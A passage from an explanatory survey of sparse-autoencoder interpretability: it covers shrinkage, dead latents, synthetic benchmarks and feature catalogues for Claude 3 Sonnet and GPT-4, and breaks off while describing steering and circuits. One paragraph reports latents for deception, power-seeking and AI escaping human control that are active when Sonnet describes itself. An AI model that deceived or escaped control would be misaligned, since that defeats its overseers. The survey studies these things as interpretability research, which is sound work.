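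### Shrinkage and dead latents

The L1 penalty makes the SAE report strengths that are too low. Suppose that one feature is active at strength 1 and a latent has exactly the right direction. If the latent's activation is f, its part of the loss is

(1 − f)² + λf

The slope of this expression is −2(1 − f) + λ, which is zero at f = 1 − λ/2. At λ = 0.2, the latent's activation is therefore 0.9 instead of 1. In general, a feature of strength s produces an activation of s − λ/2, so every feature loses the same amount. A feature at strength 0.5 comes out as 0.4, which is 20% too low, and one at 0.1 or below comes out as 0. This bias is called shrinkage. More training data cannot remove it, because the reduced value minimizes the loss.

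The second fault is that some latents stop activating. ReLU outputs zero for any negative input, so when a latent's total is negative, a small change in its weights doesn't affect the output, and training on that input doesn't change them. If the total is negative for every input, the latent stays inactive and is called dead. An SAE with 70,000 latents may have far fewer working ones.

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe several remedies for dead latents. Early SAEs periodically reset dead latents with new weights. Later ones added an artificial training signal or an auxiliary loss, such as one that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. Without such help, a large share of latents can die when the true directions are similar. In a synthetic test with 1,024 features whose directions overlapped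 strongly, more than 95% of the latents in one type of SAE died. The paper's own design, which weakens the penalty on latents that are often active and adds a second penalty for stability, reduced this to about 41%.

### Gated, TopK and JumpReLU versions

Several newer designs reduce shrinkage by separating the decision about which latents are active from the estimate of how active they are.

A gated SAE uses two encoders. One determines whether each latent is on, and the other estimates its strength. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first. Karvonen and colleagues put the extra computation at 50% for each pass through the SAE.

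A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty. The person training it therefore chooses the number of active latents directly. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, which lets complicated inputs use more latents than simple ones.

JumpReLU sets a latent to zero if its value is below a threshold and leaves it unchanged if it is above. A ReLU with a negative bias also removes small values, but it reduces the large ones by the size of the bias.

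Karvonen and colleagues kept the standard design but changed the penalty from f to f^p and lowered p from 1 to 0.2 during training. At p = 0.2, an activation of 1 adds 1 to the penalty and an activation of 0.5 adds 0.87, so the total is close to the number of active latents. The change also reduced shrinkage and gave results comparable to those of gated SAEs.

None of these changes eliminates dead latents. According to Chaudhry and colleagues, the strict cut-offs in TopK and JumpReLU make the problem worse, and both designs still depend on auxiliary losses.

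The table compares the rules on the pentagon of five features in two dimensions. It assumes an encoder that already has the five correct directions, so any mistakes come from the rule alone. The ReLU has a bias of −0.309, JumpReLU has a threshold of 0.5, and TopK keeps one latent.

| Features on, at strength 1 | ReLU | JumpReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 at 0.69 | 1 at 1 | 1 at 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 at 1 | 1 and 2 at 1.31 | 1 or 2 at 1.31 |
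| 1 and 3 | 2 at 0.31 | 2 at 0.62 | 2 at 0.62 |

When only one feature is active, JumpReLU and TopK recover its correct strength, but ReLU does not. When two neighbouring features are active, JumpReLU and TopK overestimate their strengths. When features 1 and 3 are active, all three rules falsely detect feature 2.

### When the sparsest code is wrong

The last row of the table shows a problem that no choice of encoder can solve, because features 1 and 3 together give the same activation vector as feature 2 at strength 0.618. The true explanation uses two latents with a total activation of 2, and the false one uses one latent at 0.618. The false explanation is sparser by either measure, and changing λ doesn't help because both explanations have zero reconstruction error.

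The same preference can affect the dictionary itself, even when the features don't overlap. In the earlier colour-and-shape code, the five colours and five shapes have mutually perpendicular directions. A dictionary of ten latents describes a red circle with two of them, at a total activation of 2. A dictionary of 25 latents, one for each kind of object, describes it with one latent at an activation of 1.41, the length of the combined vector. The loss is therefore lower with one latent for red circles than with separate latents for red and for circle, if the dictionary has room for the combinations. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a research post, reports that SAEs learned combinations in place of the true features, and largely continued to do so even when 75% of the training examples contained only one true feature.

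An SAE finds the sparsest description it can, so it recovers the network's own features only if those features give the sparsest description.

### When theory guarantees recovery

Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which the sparsest code must be the true one. One standard theorem uses the largest overlap μ between any two directions in the dictionary. If an activation vector is a sum of fewer than

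(1 + 1/μ) / 2

of these directions, no other code is equally sparse, and minimizing the L1 total finds it. In the pentagon, μ is 0.809 and the limit is 1.12, so the theorem covers one active feature but not two. This agrees with the table.

The guarantee is stronger in spaces with more dimensions but still modest. Among 100,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the largest overlap is about 0.2, so the theorem guarantees recovery only when at most two features are active. The limit is this low because the guarantee must hold for every combination of features, including the worst. Typical combinations can often be recovered with many more features active.

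For an SAE to succeed, several other things have to be true as well:

- The activation vector really is a sum of a few fixed directions, with little left over.
- The active features don't closely imitate an inactive one. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that the large dictionaries used for language models necessarily violate the formal version of this condition.
- The features occur in varied combinations. If two features always appear together in the same proportion, the data contain only their sum, and no method can separate them.
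- The encoder can compute the right code. The theorem concerns an ideal search with a known dictionary, while an SAE has to learn the dictionary and estimate each code with one weighted sum and a cut-off.

Nobody can check all of these for a language model. Researchers have therefore tested SAEs on data for which they know the right answer.

### Synthetic data

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) ran the first such test of this kind of SAE in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated vectors from 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They then trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on these vectors and looked for the latent closest to each true direction. They were slightly surprised that the SAEs recovered the directions almost completely.

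This worked for values of λ across a tenfold range and for dictionaries with one to eight times the true number of features. When λ was too low, the SAEs reconstructed the vectors well but did not find the true directions. A low reconstruction error therefore did not prove that an SAE had found the true features, even in this favourable case.

Korznikov and colleagues made the task much harder, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and average number of active latents. They also measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the vectors that the reconstruction reproduces.

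| Type of SAE | Features recovered, all equally common | Features recovered, some much rarer than others |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a nested design) | almost none | 7–9% |

The three designs that recovered almost nothing in the first case still explained about 67% of the variance. In the second case, all four explained about 71%, but nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common.

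The interference estimate √(k/m) suggests why the two studies had such different results. The typical interference is 0.14 of a feature's strength with five features active in 256 dimensions, and 0.45 with 20 active in 100 dimensions. Real models may be closer to the first case. But TopK's near-perfect score shows that the data contained enough information to identify equally common features, so the other designs failed because of how they were trained.

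In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average, 34 features are active at a time, and some features are active far more often than others. Many form hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents because they assumed that a real language model also has more features than any SAE has latents.

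They scored each latent as a detector of the feature it matched best, using the F1 score. This combines precision, the share of a latent's activations that are correct, with recall, the share of the feature's appearances that the latent catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best SAEs reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The comparison is unequal, since an SAE receives no labels, but it shows that the vectors contained information the SAEs missed.

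Of the designs tested, a matching-pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction but recovered the true features poorly. It picks its latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved, but its latents matched the true features less well. The greater overlap between features gave it more ways to combine wrong directions into a good reconstruction.

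The features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data are directions by construction, so they conclude that SAEs have faults of their own. They are right, but some of the shortfall comes from using 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. When there are too few latents, one that mixes several features can lower the reconstruction error more than one that represents a single feature.

### The wrong number of active latents

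L0 is the average number of active latents per input. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that choosing the wrong L0 changes which directions an SAE learns. Many researchers had treated the choice as a matter of taste, since a lower L0 gives a simpler description and a higher one gives a better reconstruction.

The smallest test had five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, with two active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. Another SAE started at the correct solution but had its L0 set to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. When feature 0 tended to occur with the other four features, the latents for those four each took on some of feature 0's direction. When feature 0 tended to be absent while the others were active, their latents took on some of the opposite direction.

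Suppose features A and B are perpendicular, both have strength 1, and the SAE may use only one latent. If the latent points exactly along A, it reconstructs A perfectly when A is alone and leaves an error of 1 when B is also active. Tilting the latent 10° towards B adds an error of 0.03 when A is alone but removes 0.34 when both are active. The tilt therefore lowers the average error even if A appears alone ten times as often as with B.

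Negative mixing may be the more serious problem in language, because most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

In a larger test, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, they compared a trained SAE with one they built from the correct directions. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, and the correct one had 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and by that measure they would have rejected the correct SAE. An L0 of 18 also did harm, but it left many latents correct, whereas an L0 of 5 affected every latent.

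These tests involved no superposition, since the features were perpendicular and there were more dimensions than features. The errors came entirely from the limit on active latents and from the correlations between features.

As a possible remedy, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how much the latents' directions overlap. In the toy data, the overlap was smallest at the true L0. They applied a related measure to Gemma-2-2B, and the L0 it indicated matched the one at which a few latents best detected known concepts. They infer that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

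### Chess and Othello

Board games let researchers test sparse autoencoders on real trained networks while knowing at least some of what those networks should represent. Karvonen and colleagues used two small transformers trained to predict the next move from game records, one for chess and one for Othello. The records never show the board, but earlier work with probes had found that both models represent its state.

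Karvonen and colleagues listed properties such as "there is a white knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways. Coverage takes the F1 score of the latent that best detects each property and averages it over all the properties. Board reconstruction measures how well the latents together recover the whole board, using only those that are right about some property at least 95% of the time when they are active. The table gives the best scores.

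| Method | Chess coverage | Chess board | Othello coverage | Othello board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The low scores for random weights show that the SAEs mostly picked up something the models had learned. The gap between coverage and board reconstruction suggests that some latents represent arrangements of pieces rather than single pieces. A latent that fires only when a knight is on f3, but in just a third of those positions, has an F1 score of 0.5. Several such latents, each for a different arrangement that includes the knight, could together recover its position almost perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues did find latents for common arrangements of pieces, which resemble the latent for red circles in the dictionary that had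 none for red.

The low coverage doesn't prove that the SAEs failed, because the researchers chose the properties and the models may represent the board differently, as the Othello network did with "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Karvonen and colleagues avoided that particular mismatch by using only the positions just before White's move, but they could not rule out others.

### From known features to language models

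Poor results on synthetic data are more informative than good ones. If an SAE design fails even when every feature is a direction and the researchers have set L0 correctly, there is little reason to trust it on a language model. Success shows only that the design works under those conditions.

Some of those assumptions may fail in a language model, whose true features nobody can list. Some features, such as the circle for the days of the week, are not single directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn in *SynthSAEBench* that real networks may also have properties that nobody has thought to include in synthetic data.

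Sharkey, Braun and Millidge ran into this difficulty in 2022. They reasoned that SAEs of different sizes should agree when they have found the true features, because a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. In the synthetic data, agreement peaked at the right settings, but in a small language model, the average similarity between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4. The researchers could not tell whether the SAEs were too small or insufficiently trained, whether the data were noisy, or whether the model had no consistent set of features to find. Sharkey later strongly suspected insufficient training.

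Without a list of true features, researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores, and some of these are unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six scores from SAEBench, the standard collection. Two of them are computed by deleting the latents most closely tied to a concept and measuring the effect on classifiers. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. On synthetic data with known features, one of the two was negatively correlated with true quality when many latents were deleted.

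The most reliable score measures how well a few latents can detect known concepts across 113 datasets, but even this score did not separate variants of the same design well. Chanin trained four variants from three random starting points, and on several of the other scores a different variant did best each time.

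## Catalogues of features, from one small layer to millions

The first teams to train SAEs on language models judged the latents mainly by reading them, using methods already applied to neurons. This produced catalogues of latents with examples and labels. The largest dictionaries grew from about 130,000 latents in October 2023 to 34 million in May 2024.

### The first labelled latents

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of two small Pythia models, with 512 and 1,024 dimensions. They scored the latents using a procedure OpenAI had designed for neurons. GPT-4 described each latent, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the latent's activations. The paper lists results for the first five latents of one layer, where the order of the latents is arbitrary. A latent for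 the letter W and words that begin with it scored 0.55. One for legal terms scored 0.19, and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is no better than a useless description would score.

In the early layers, latents scored far higher on average than single coordinates of the stream, random directions, principal components, or independent components, which are the directions along which the activations depart most from a bell curve. The lead shrank with depth, and in layer 4 the latents scored about the same as independent components. In the final layer they were barely ahead. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that late latents may be easier to describe by the words they make the model predict, which GPT-4 was not shown.

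Dictionaries with fewer latents than the stream has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, although they reconstructed the activation vectors less accurately. Readable latents alone are therefore not evidence of superposition, since a method can produce them without finding more directions than there are dimensions.

### A layer of 512 neurons

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, which they called the simplest language model they profoundly did not understand. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

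The team at Anthropic had first tried to train models without superposition by forcing the neurons to be very sparse. Even when only one neuron could be active at a time, the neurons stayed polysemantic, because a polysemantic neuron can give a lower loss. Suppose four kinds of context are equally common, never occur together, and are each followed by a different word, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on for only the first context, the model predicts that word with certainty but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for two of the contexts, the model always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues concluded that language models trained in the usual way would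 tend to learn polysemantic neurons whatever their design, so they left the model unchanged and extracted latents afterwards.

They trained SAEs on 8 billion of the layer's activation vectors. The dictionaries ranged from 512 latents, one per neuron, to 131,072. The team studied one with 4,096 latents most closely. Of its latents, 168 never activated on 100 million examples, and another 292 activated on fewer than one in a million. The team set both groups aside, which left 3,636.

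Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, then rated a random sample without knowing which units were latents and which were neurons. The rating had four main parts:

- up to 3 points for confidence in an interpretation
- up to 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fitted it
- up to 3 for how well the words that the unit made more likely fitted it
- up to 3 for how specific it was

Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their top examples, so Jermyn saw examples from 11 equal bands between zero and the unit's highest activation and scored each band separately, out of a maximum of 14. The sample contained 412 bands from 162 latents and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The median band from a latent scored 12.

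The difference is very large, but it is based on the ratings of one person, who belonged to the team. Latents also scored higher than neurons in an automated test, though by a smaller margin. Anthropic's model Claude was given a description of each unit and had to predict which words the unit would make more likely. Claude's accuracy averaged 58% for neurons and 74% for latents, compared with 50% for guessing.

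### A latent for Arabic script

For closer checks, Bricken and colleagues picked a few latents whose concepts a computer can recognise, such as DNA sequences and Hebrew. They acknowledged that they had cherry-picked these. One latent seemed to respond to Arabic script, whose characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters. For a piece of text s, the team calculated

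log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

which is positive if s is more likely to occur in Arabic script than in the data as a whole.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5.

The latent does not fire on all Arabic text. In a random set of examples, it did not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", five times, and each time another latent for Arabic script fired instead. When a character takes up two tokens, a different latent fires on the first and this one fires on the second. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent's activity and the Unicode test was 0.74.

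Most of the tokens that the latent makes more likely are Arabic characters or fragments of them, and removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text.

The team also checked that the SAE had not simply found a single neuron that already responded to Arabic script. The latent's direction gives 27 neurons a weight of at least 0.1 in absolute value, and the three largest weights are negative. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. The team searched the top 20 examples of every neuron for Arabic script and found only one, so anyone studying the model neuron by neuron would have missed this concept.

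Finally, the team trained a second transformer from a different random start and fitted a new SAE to it. One of the new latents had a correlation of 0.91 with the original latent.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

A one-layer model learns little, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. About two weeks later, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) described a TopK SAE trained on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens, taken five-sixths of the way through the model.

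| Model | Dictionary size | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | 4,096 | 4% | 3,928 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

The largest dictionary for Sonnet was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could die without countermeasures. They kept this share low by initializing each latent's encoder weights to match its decoder direction and adding an auxiliary loss for dead latents. As a result, their dictionary had more live latents than one twice its size.

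Both teams counted a latent as dead if it did not fire for 10 million tokens. A latent that fires once in 100 million tokens has a 90% chance of being counted as dead, so some "dead" latents might detect very rare things. However, Bricken and colleagues could interpret almost none of the rarest latents in their small model.

Many of Sonnet's latents respond to a meaning rather than to particular words. One latent fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and Greek. It also fires on photographs of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues trained the SAE only on text.

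Another latent first attracted attention because it fired on a Python variable misspelled as "rihgt". It fired on the same misspelling in C and Scheme but not in an English sentence, so it was neither specific to Python nor a general detector of typing errors. It also fired on division by zero and on adding a string of text to a number, which involve no misspelling. The team concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, though probably not all of them.

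A third latent fires on the names of functions that add numbers. It fires on a function called "bar" if the code defines "bar" as addition or if "bar" calls another function that adds. It does not fire if "bar" calls a function that multiplies, so a fixed list of words could not account for its behaviour.

These latents could still have been copies of neurons in earlier layers, since those neurons add their output to the residual stream. The team compared the activity of each latent in a random sample with that of every earlier neuron. For 82% of the latents, the best match had a correlation of 0.3 or less. In random samples of 100 latents and 100 neurons, descriptions also predicted the activity of the latents significantly better than that of the neurons.

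### Specificity and sensitivity

A catalogue entry usually shows the text that activates a latent most strongly, which makes the latent's label look more accurate than it is. If a latent is labelled "the Golden Gate Bridge", it should fire only when the bridge comes up, which interpretability researchers call specificity, and whenever the bridge comes up, which they call sensitivity. These correspond to the precision and recall used to score latents on synthetic data. The top 20 examples are a poor test of specificity because they leave out weak activations, and three out of four of the Arabic latent's weak activations were wrong. They cannot test sensitivity at all because they never include text about the concept that failed to activate the latent.

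To measure specificity in Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues sampled about 1,000 activations of each of four latents, across all strengths. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, graded how well the text behind each activation matched the latent's label, from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations received high grades, but the grades fell as activations became weaker. For example, the bridge latent fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and a latent for transport infrastructure, such as tunnels and ferries, fired weakly on instructions about which holes in a machine to use for particular parts.

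These weak activations may reflect how confident the model is, or how central an example is to the concept. The SAE may also have learned a slightly wrong direction, other features may interfere, or the label may be slightly wrong. Templeton and colleagues are not very concerned, because the largest activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour. They chose these four latents for their simple meanings, but a random sample of latents was also significantly more specific than neurons from the preceding layer.

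Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires a fair sample of text about the concept, collected without using the latent. Templeton and colleagues did only a basic check, using the first sentence of Wikipedia's Golden Gate Bridge article in various languages. The bridge latent had the highest average activation in every example. This result is encouraging, but it covers one famous landmark and is weak evidence about the millions of other latents.

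A label can accurately describe what activates a latent even if the latent does not activate on everything the label covers. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent in Pythia whose strong activations were nearly all on apostrophes, but it does not activate on many other apostrophes. One other latent activates on those in words like "I'll", and another on those in words like "don't".

Automated labels often have the same fault, and the usual score does little to penalize it. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" gets a high score, although the latent doesn't fire on most uses of the word. If "stop" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of text, and 50 of these follow "don't" or "can't", the label accounts for all 50 activations but also predicts 950 that don't happen. A test that combines passages where the latent fired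 with a few random passages will rarely include any of the 950. The problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose latents are more specific.

Checking a label on enough text to catch such errors takes a lot of compute if GPT-4 has to make every prediction. Gao and colleagues therefore used labels that need less compute, each a set of short word patterns with gaps. A program takes text that activates a latent, finds the shortest ending that still activates it at half strength or more, and tests which words in that ending can be replaced without deactivating the latent. For one latent, 97% of the activations the patterns predicted were correct, but the patterns accounted for only 56% of its activations. For another, the figures were 6% and 5%.

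Gao and colleagues also combined the test of labels with a test of the model. In GPT-2 small, they replaced the latents' real activations with the ones the word patterns predicted, rebuilt the layer's output from them, and ran the rest of the model. The result explained more of the model than pairs of adjacent words alone could, which is a low bar. Word patterns are too simple to describe abstract latents like the one for code errors, so the test understates what better labels could do. But they also reported that many randomly chosen activations, especially in GPT-4, were not yet adequately monosemantic.

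How readable a catalogue appears depends on how its labels are tested. When Cunningham and colleagues scored their labels on random text without the top examples, the scores fell sharply. Latents still did better than the alternatives, especially in early layers. A small sample of random text may be unfair to latents, because a rare latent may not fire strongly anywhere in it.

### What a count measures

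The trainer chooses the dictionary size before training, so "34 million features" is a setting of the SAE, not a measurement of Claude 3 Sonnet. Even the number of live latents depends on that size and on the training method. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could give every activation vector its own latent and rebuild each one perfectly with a single active latent, but these latents would explain nothing.

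Some of the latents that a larger dictionary adds cover concepts that were missing before. For example, the two larger dictionaries for Sonnet have a group of latents about earthquakes, while the smallest has none in the corresponding region. Other new latents divide an existing concept more finely. One latent for San Francisco becomes two and then eleven as the dictionary grows. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, one of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Whether these count as a hundred features or as one depends on the purpose of the count.

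A count of latents can also include near-copies. Neel Nanda repeated the work on another one-layer model and found that more than half of the latents fired very rarely, and that almost all of these had learned the same encoder direction. On one input, 95% of the rare latents fired together. A total across all of a model's layers also includes near-copies, because latents in different layers often represent the same thing and point in similar directions.

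A count of features doesn't show how many are missing either. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London and name dozens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the name of each borough and had Sonnet describe the five most active latents. A person then judged whether any description singled out that borough. In the largest dictionary, they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

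Most of the missing concepts were rare. The team took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and compared how often their names occurred in the training text with whether they had their own latent. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a latent if its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. With 12 million live latents, that is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance.

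An SAE's output can contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, if one latent stands for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York State", the two together identify New York City. So finding no latent for New York City in the catalogue doesn't show that the model has no representation of it.

Templeton and colleagues think they probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than Sonnet has, even at the one layer they studied. They estimate that using their method to find every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training Sonnet did. Gao and colleagues found that larger models also need larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their 16-million-latent SAE, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% as much computing power.

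### Open catalogues

Sonnet and GPT-4 are private models, and few people outside the companies can afford to train SAEs on every layer of a large model. Several groups have therefore published trained SAEs for open models. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, and for selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. *Llama Scope* (2024) added 256 SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released SAEs for the same model and a much larger one in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*.

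Newer collections cover more models and more parts of each. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for all layers of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes tools that span several layers and transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that predict the output of part of the network from its input. Each SAE trained on a base model also has a version adapted to the chat model. This matters because the training text influences which latents an SAE learns. According to a summary, *Qwen-Scope SAEs Unlock Actionable LLM Internals*, a similar collection covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with up to about 128,000 latents per layer. Anyone can browse many of these catalogues on the website Neuronpedia.

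Dictionaries for the largest open models take a lot of data. For a first look at one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, Goodfire's *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale* reports collecting activations for 3 billion tokens. The compressed activations filled about 33 terabytes. Collecting them at 100 tokens per second would have taken about a year, so the company had to build a much faster system.

The catalogues have grown, but their makers have not necessarily become more confident in the method. When the Google DeepMind team released its most comprehensive collection, it wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had made fundamental research on tools like SAEs a lower priority.

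### Unexpected entries, rival descriptions and use by the model

The best argument for catalogues is that they contain structure nobody was looking for. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. One fired mostly on letters and one on digits, but the third followed no obvious rule. One of the tokens that activated it most strongly stands for six spaces in a row, which gave the team a clue. When they decoded the strings that most activated this latent, they found ordinary readable characters, which they did not find for the other two. The SAE and the one-layer model were trained without labels for this distinction, whereas a probe could have detected it only if someone had thought of it first and labelled examples.

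Even when a latent is readable, there may be other reasonable ways to describe the activity. Cunningham and colleagues varied the strength of the sparsity penalty and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no kink that would indicate a correct setting. They regard this as some evidence that there is no single correct dictionary, but say that confirming it would take many more experiments.

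The latents for "the" in different subjects illustrate the difficulty. The model might represent "the" and "physics" separately, and the SAE might merge them because its training penalises one active latent less than two, as with the red circle. Or the model might represent "the in a physics text" as one thing. Bricken and colleagues think the second explanation is at least partly right, because such a feature would help the model's predictions. If the model only added a boost for words that follow "the" to a boost for physics words, it would also favour everyday nouns and physics words that don't fit the grammar. A dedicated feature can favour just the nouns that physicists use, such as "Lagrangian". We can't tell which explanation is right by reading the latent's examples, since both predict the same ones.

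Examples also don't show what the model does with a latent. In a one-layer transformer, researchers can calculate from the weights which words a latent makes more likely, but they can't do this as directly in Sonnet, where half of the layers come after the SAE. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception and power-seeking, and warned that representing lies is different from telling them. When they asked Sonnet questions about itself, the active latents included one for ghosts and souls and one for artificial intelligence that escapes human control. Sonnet may use the second only to explain that its developers trained it to be harmless. To find out what such a latent contributes, researchers have to change its value and see how the answer changes.

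## Interventions on features: steering, ablation and circuits

A latent can track a concept perfectly and still have no effect on what the model does. Later layers take weighted sums of the activation vector, so a latent influences them only if its direction overlaps with the weights they use. In the three-neuron example, French text had the direction (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). If all later weights were perpendicular to that direction, an SAE could still learn a latent for French whose top examples were all in French, but removing it would not change the model's output.

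On two prompts to Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues compared how strongly each latent fired with how much the output changed when they removed it. The correlation was only 0.12, so a latent's activity was a poor predictor of its effect.

### The arithmetic of ablation and steering

An SAE splits an activation vector into latents and a remainder:

h = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + e

Here fⱼ is the activation of latent j, dⱼ is its direction, b is the decoder's bias, and e is the reconstruction error. To ablate latent j, researchers subtract its contribution:

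h′ = h − fⱼdⱼ

To steer with it, they clamp its activation to a value c of their choice:

h′ = h + (c − fⱼ)dⱼ

The rest of the model runs on h′ instead of h. Ablation sets c = 0. Both formulas keep e. Without it, researchers could not separate the effect of changing the latent from the damage from an imperfect reconstruction.

The French question from the first section had the activation vector (6, 3, 0), with French at strength 6 and "question" at strength 3. Ablating a latent for French gives (2, −1, −2), which is the vector for a question alone. Clamping the latent to 60 gives (42, 39, 18), which still contains "question" at strength 3 but is about nine times as long as the original vector.

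### The Golden Gate Bridge

Templeton and colleagues clamped Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest activation in the SAE's training data, at every token, and Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, which presented the altered model to the public, reports that the model's answers begin to focus on the bridge.

The researchers had chosen the latent's label from contexts in which the latent was active, and they tested the label by intervening in contexts in which the latent was inactive. The result shows that the direction can steer Sonnet's output towards the bridge, but not how much Sonnet relies on this latent when it answers an ordinary question about San Francisco.

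The latent for errors in code gave more detailed evidence because the team both raised and lowered its activation. When they clamped it to three times its maximum, Sonnet responded to a correct program for adding 1 and 2 with an invented error message. When they clamped it to −5 times its maximum on a program with the misspelled variable "rihgt", Sonnet gave the answer 3, as if the bug were not there. When they also added the symbol that starts a new line of code, Sonnet rewrote the program without the misspelling. A latent that only made Sonnet write about errors would not explain this correction.

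### Sparse feature circuits

Steering one latent at a time doesn't reveal how latents work together. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for the set of latents behind a whole behaviour. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs of Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The teacher", the model should prefer "is", and after "The teachers" it should prefer "are". Harder versions put other words between the subject and the verb. In "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb must agree with "athlete", although the plural "managers" is closer. Marks and colleagues measured the model's preference as

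m = log P(are) − log P(is)

and defined the indirect effect of a latent as the change in m when they run the model on "The teacher" but give the latent the value it has on "The teachers":

IE = m(with the latent at a′) − m(with the latent at a)

where a is its value on the first prompt and a′ its value on the second. A latent that detects plural subjects should have a large effect, and one that detects schools should have almost none.

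Running the model once per latent would take too long, so they estimated the effects from slopes:

IE ≈ (slope of m with respect to the latent) × (a′ − a)

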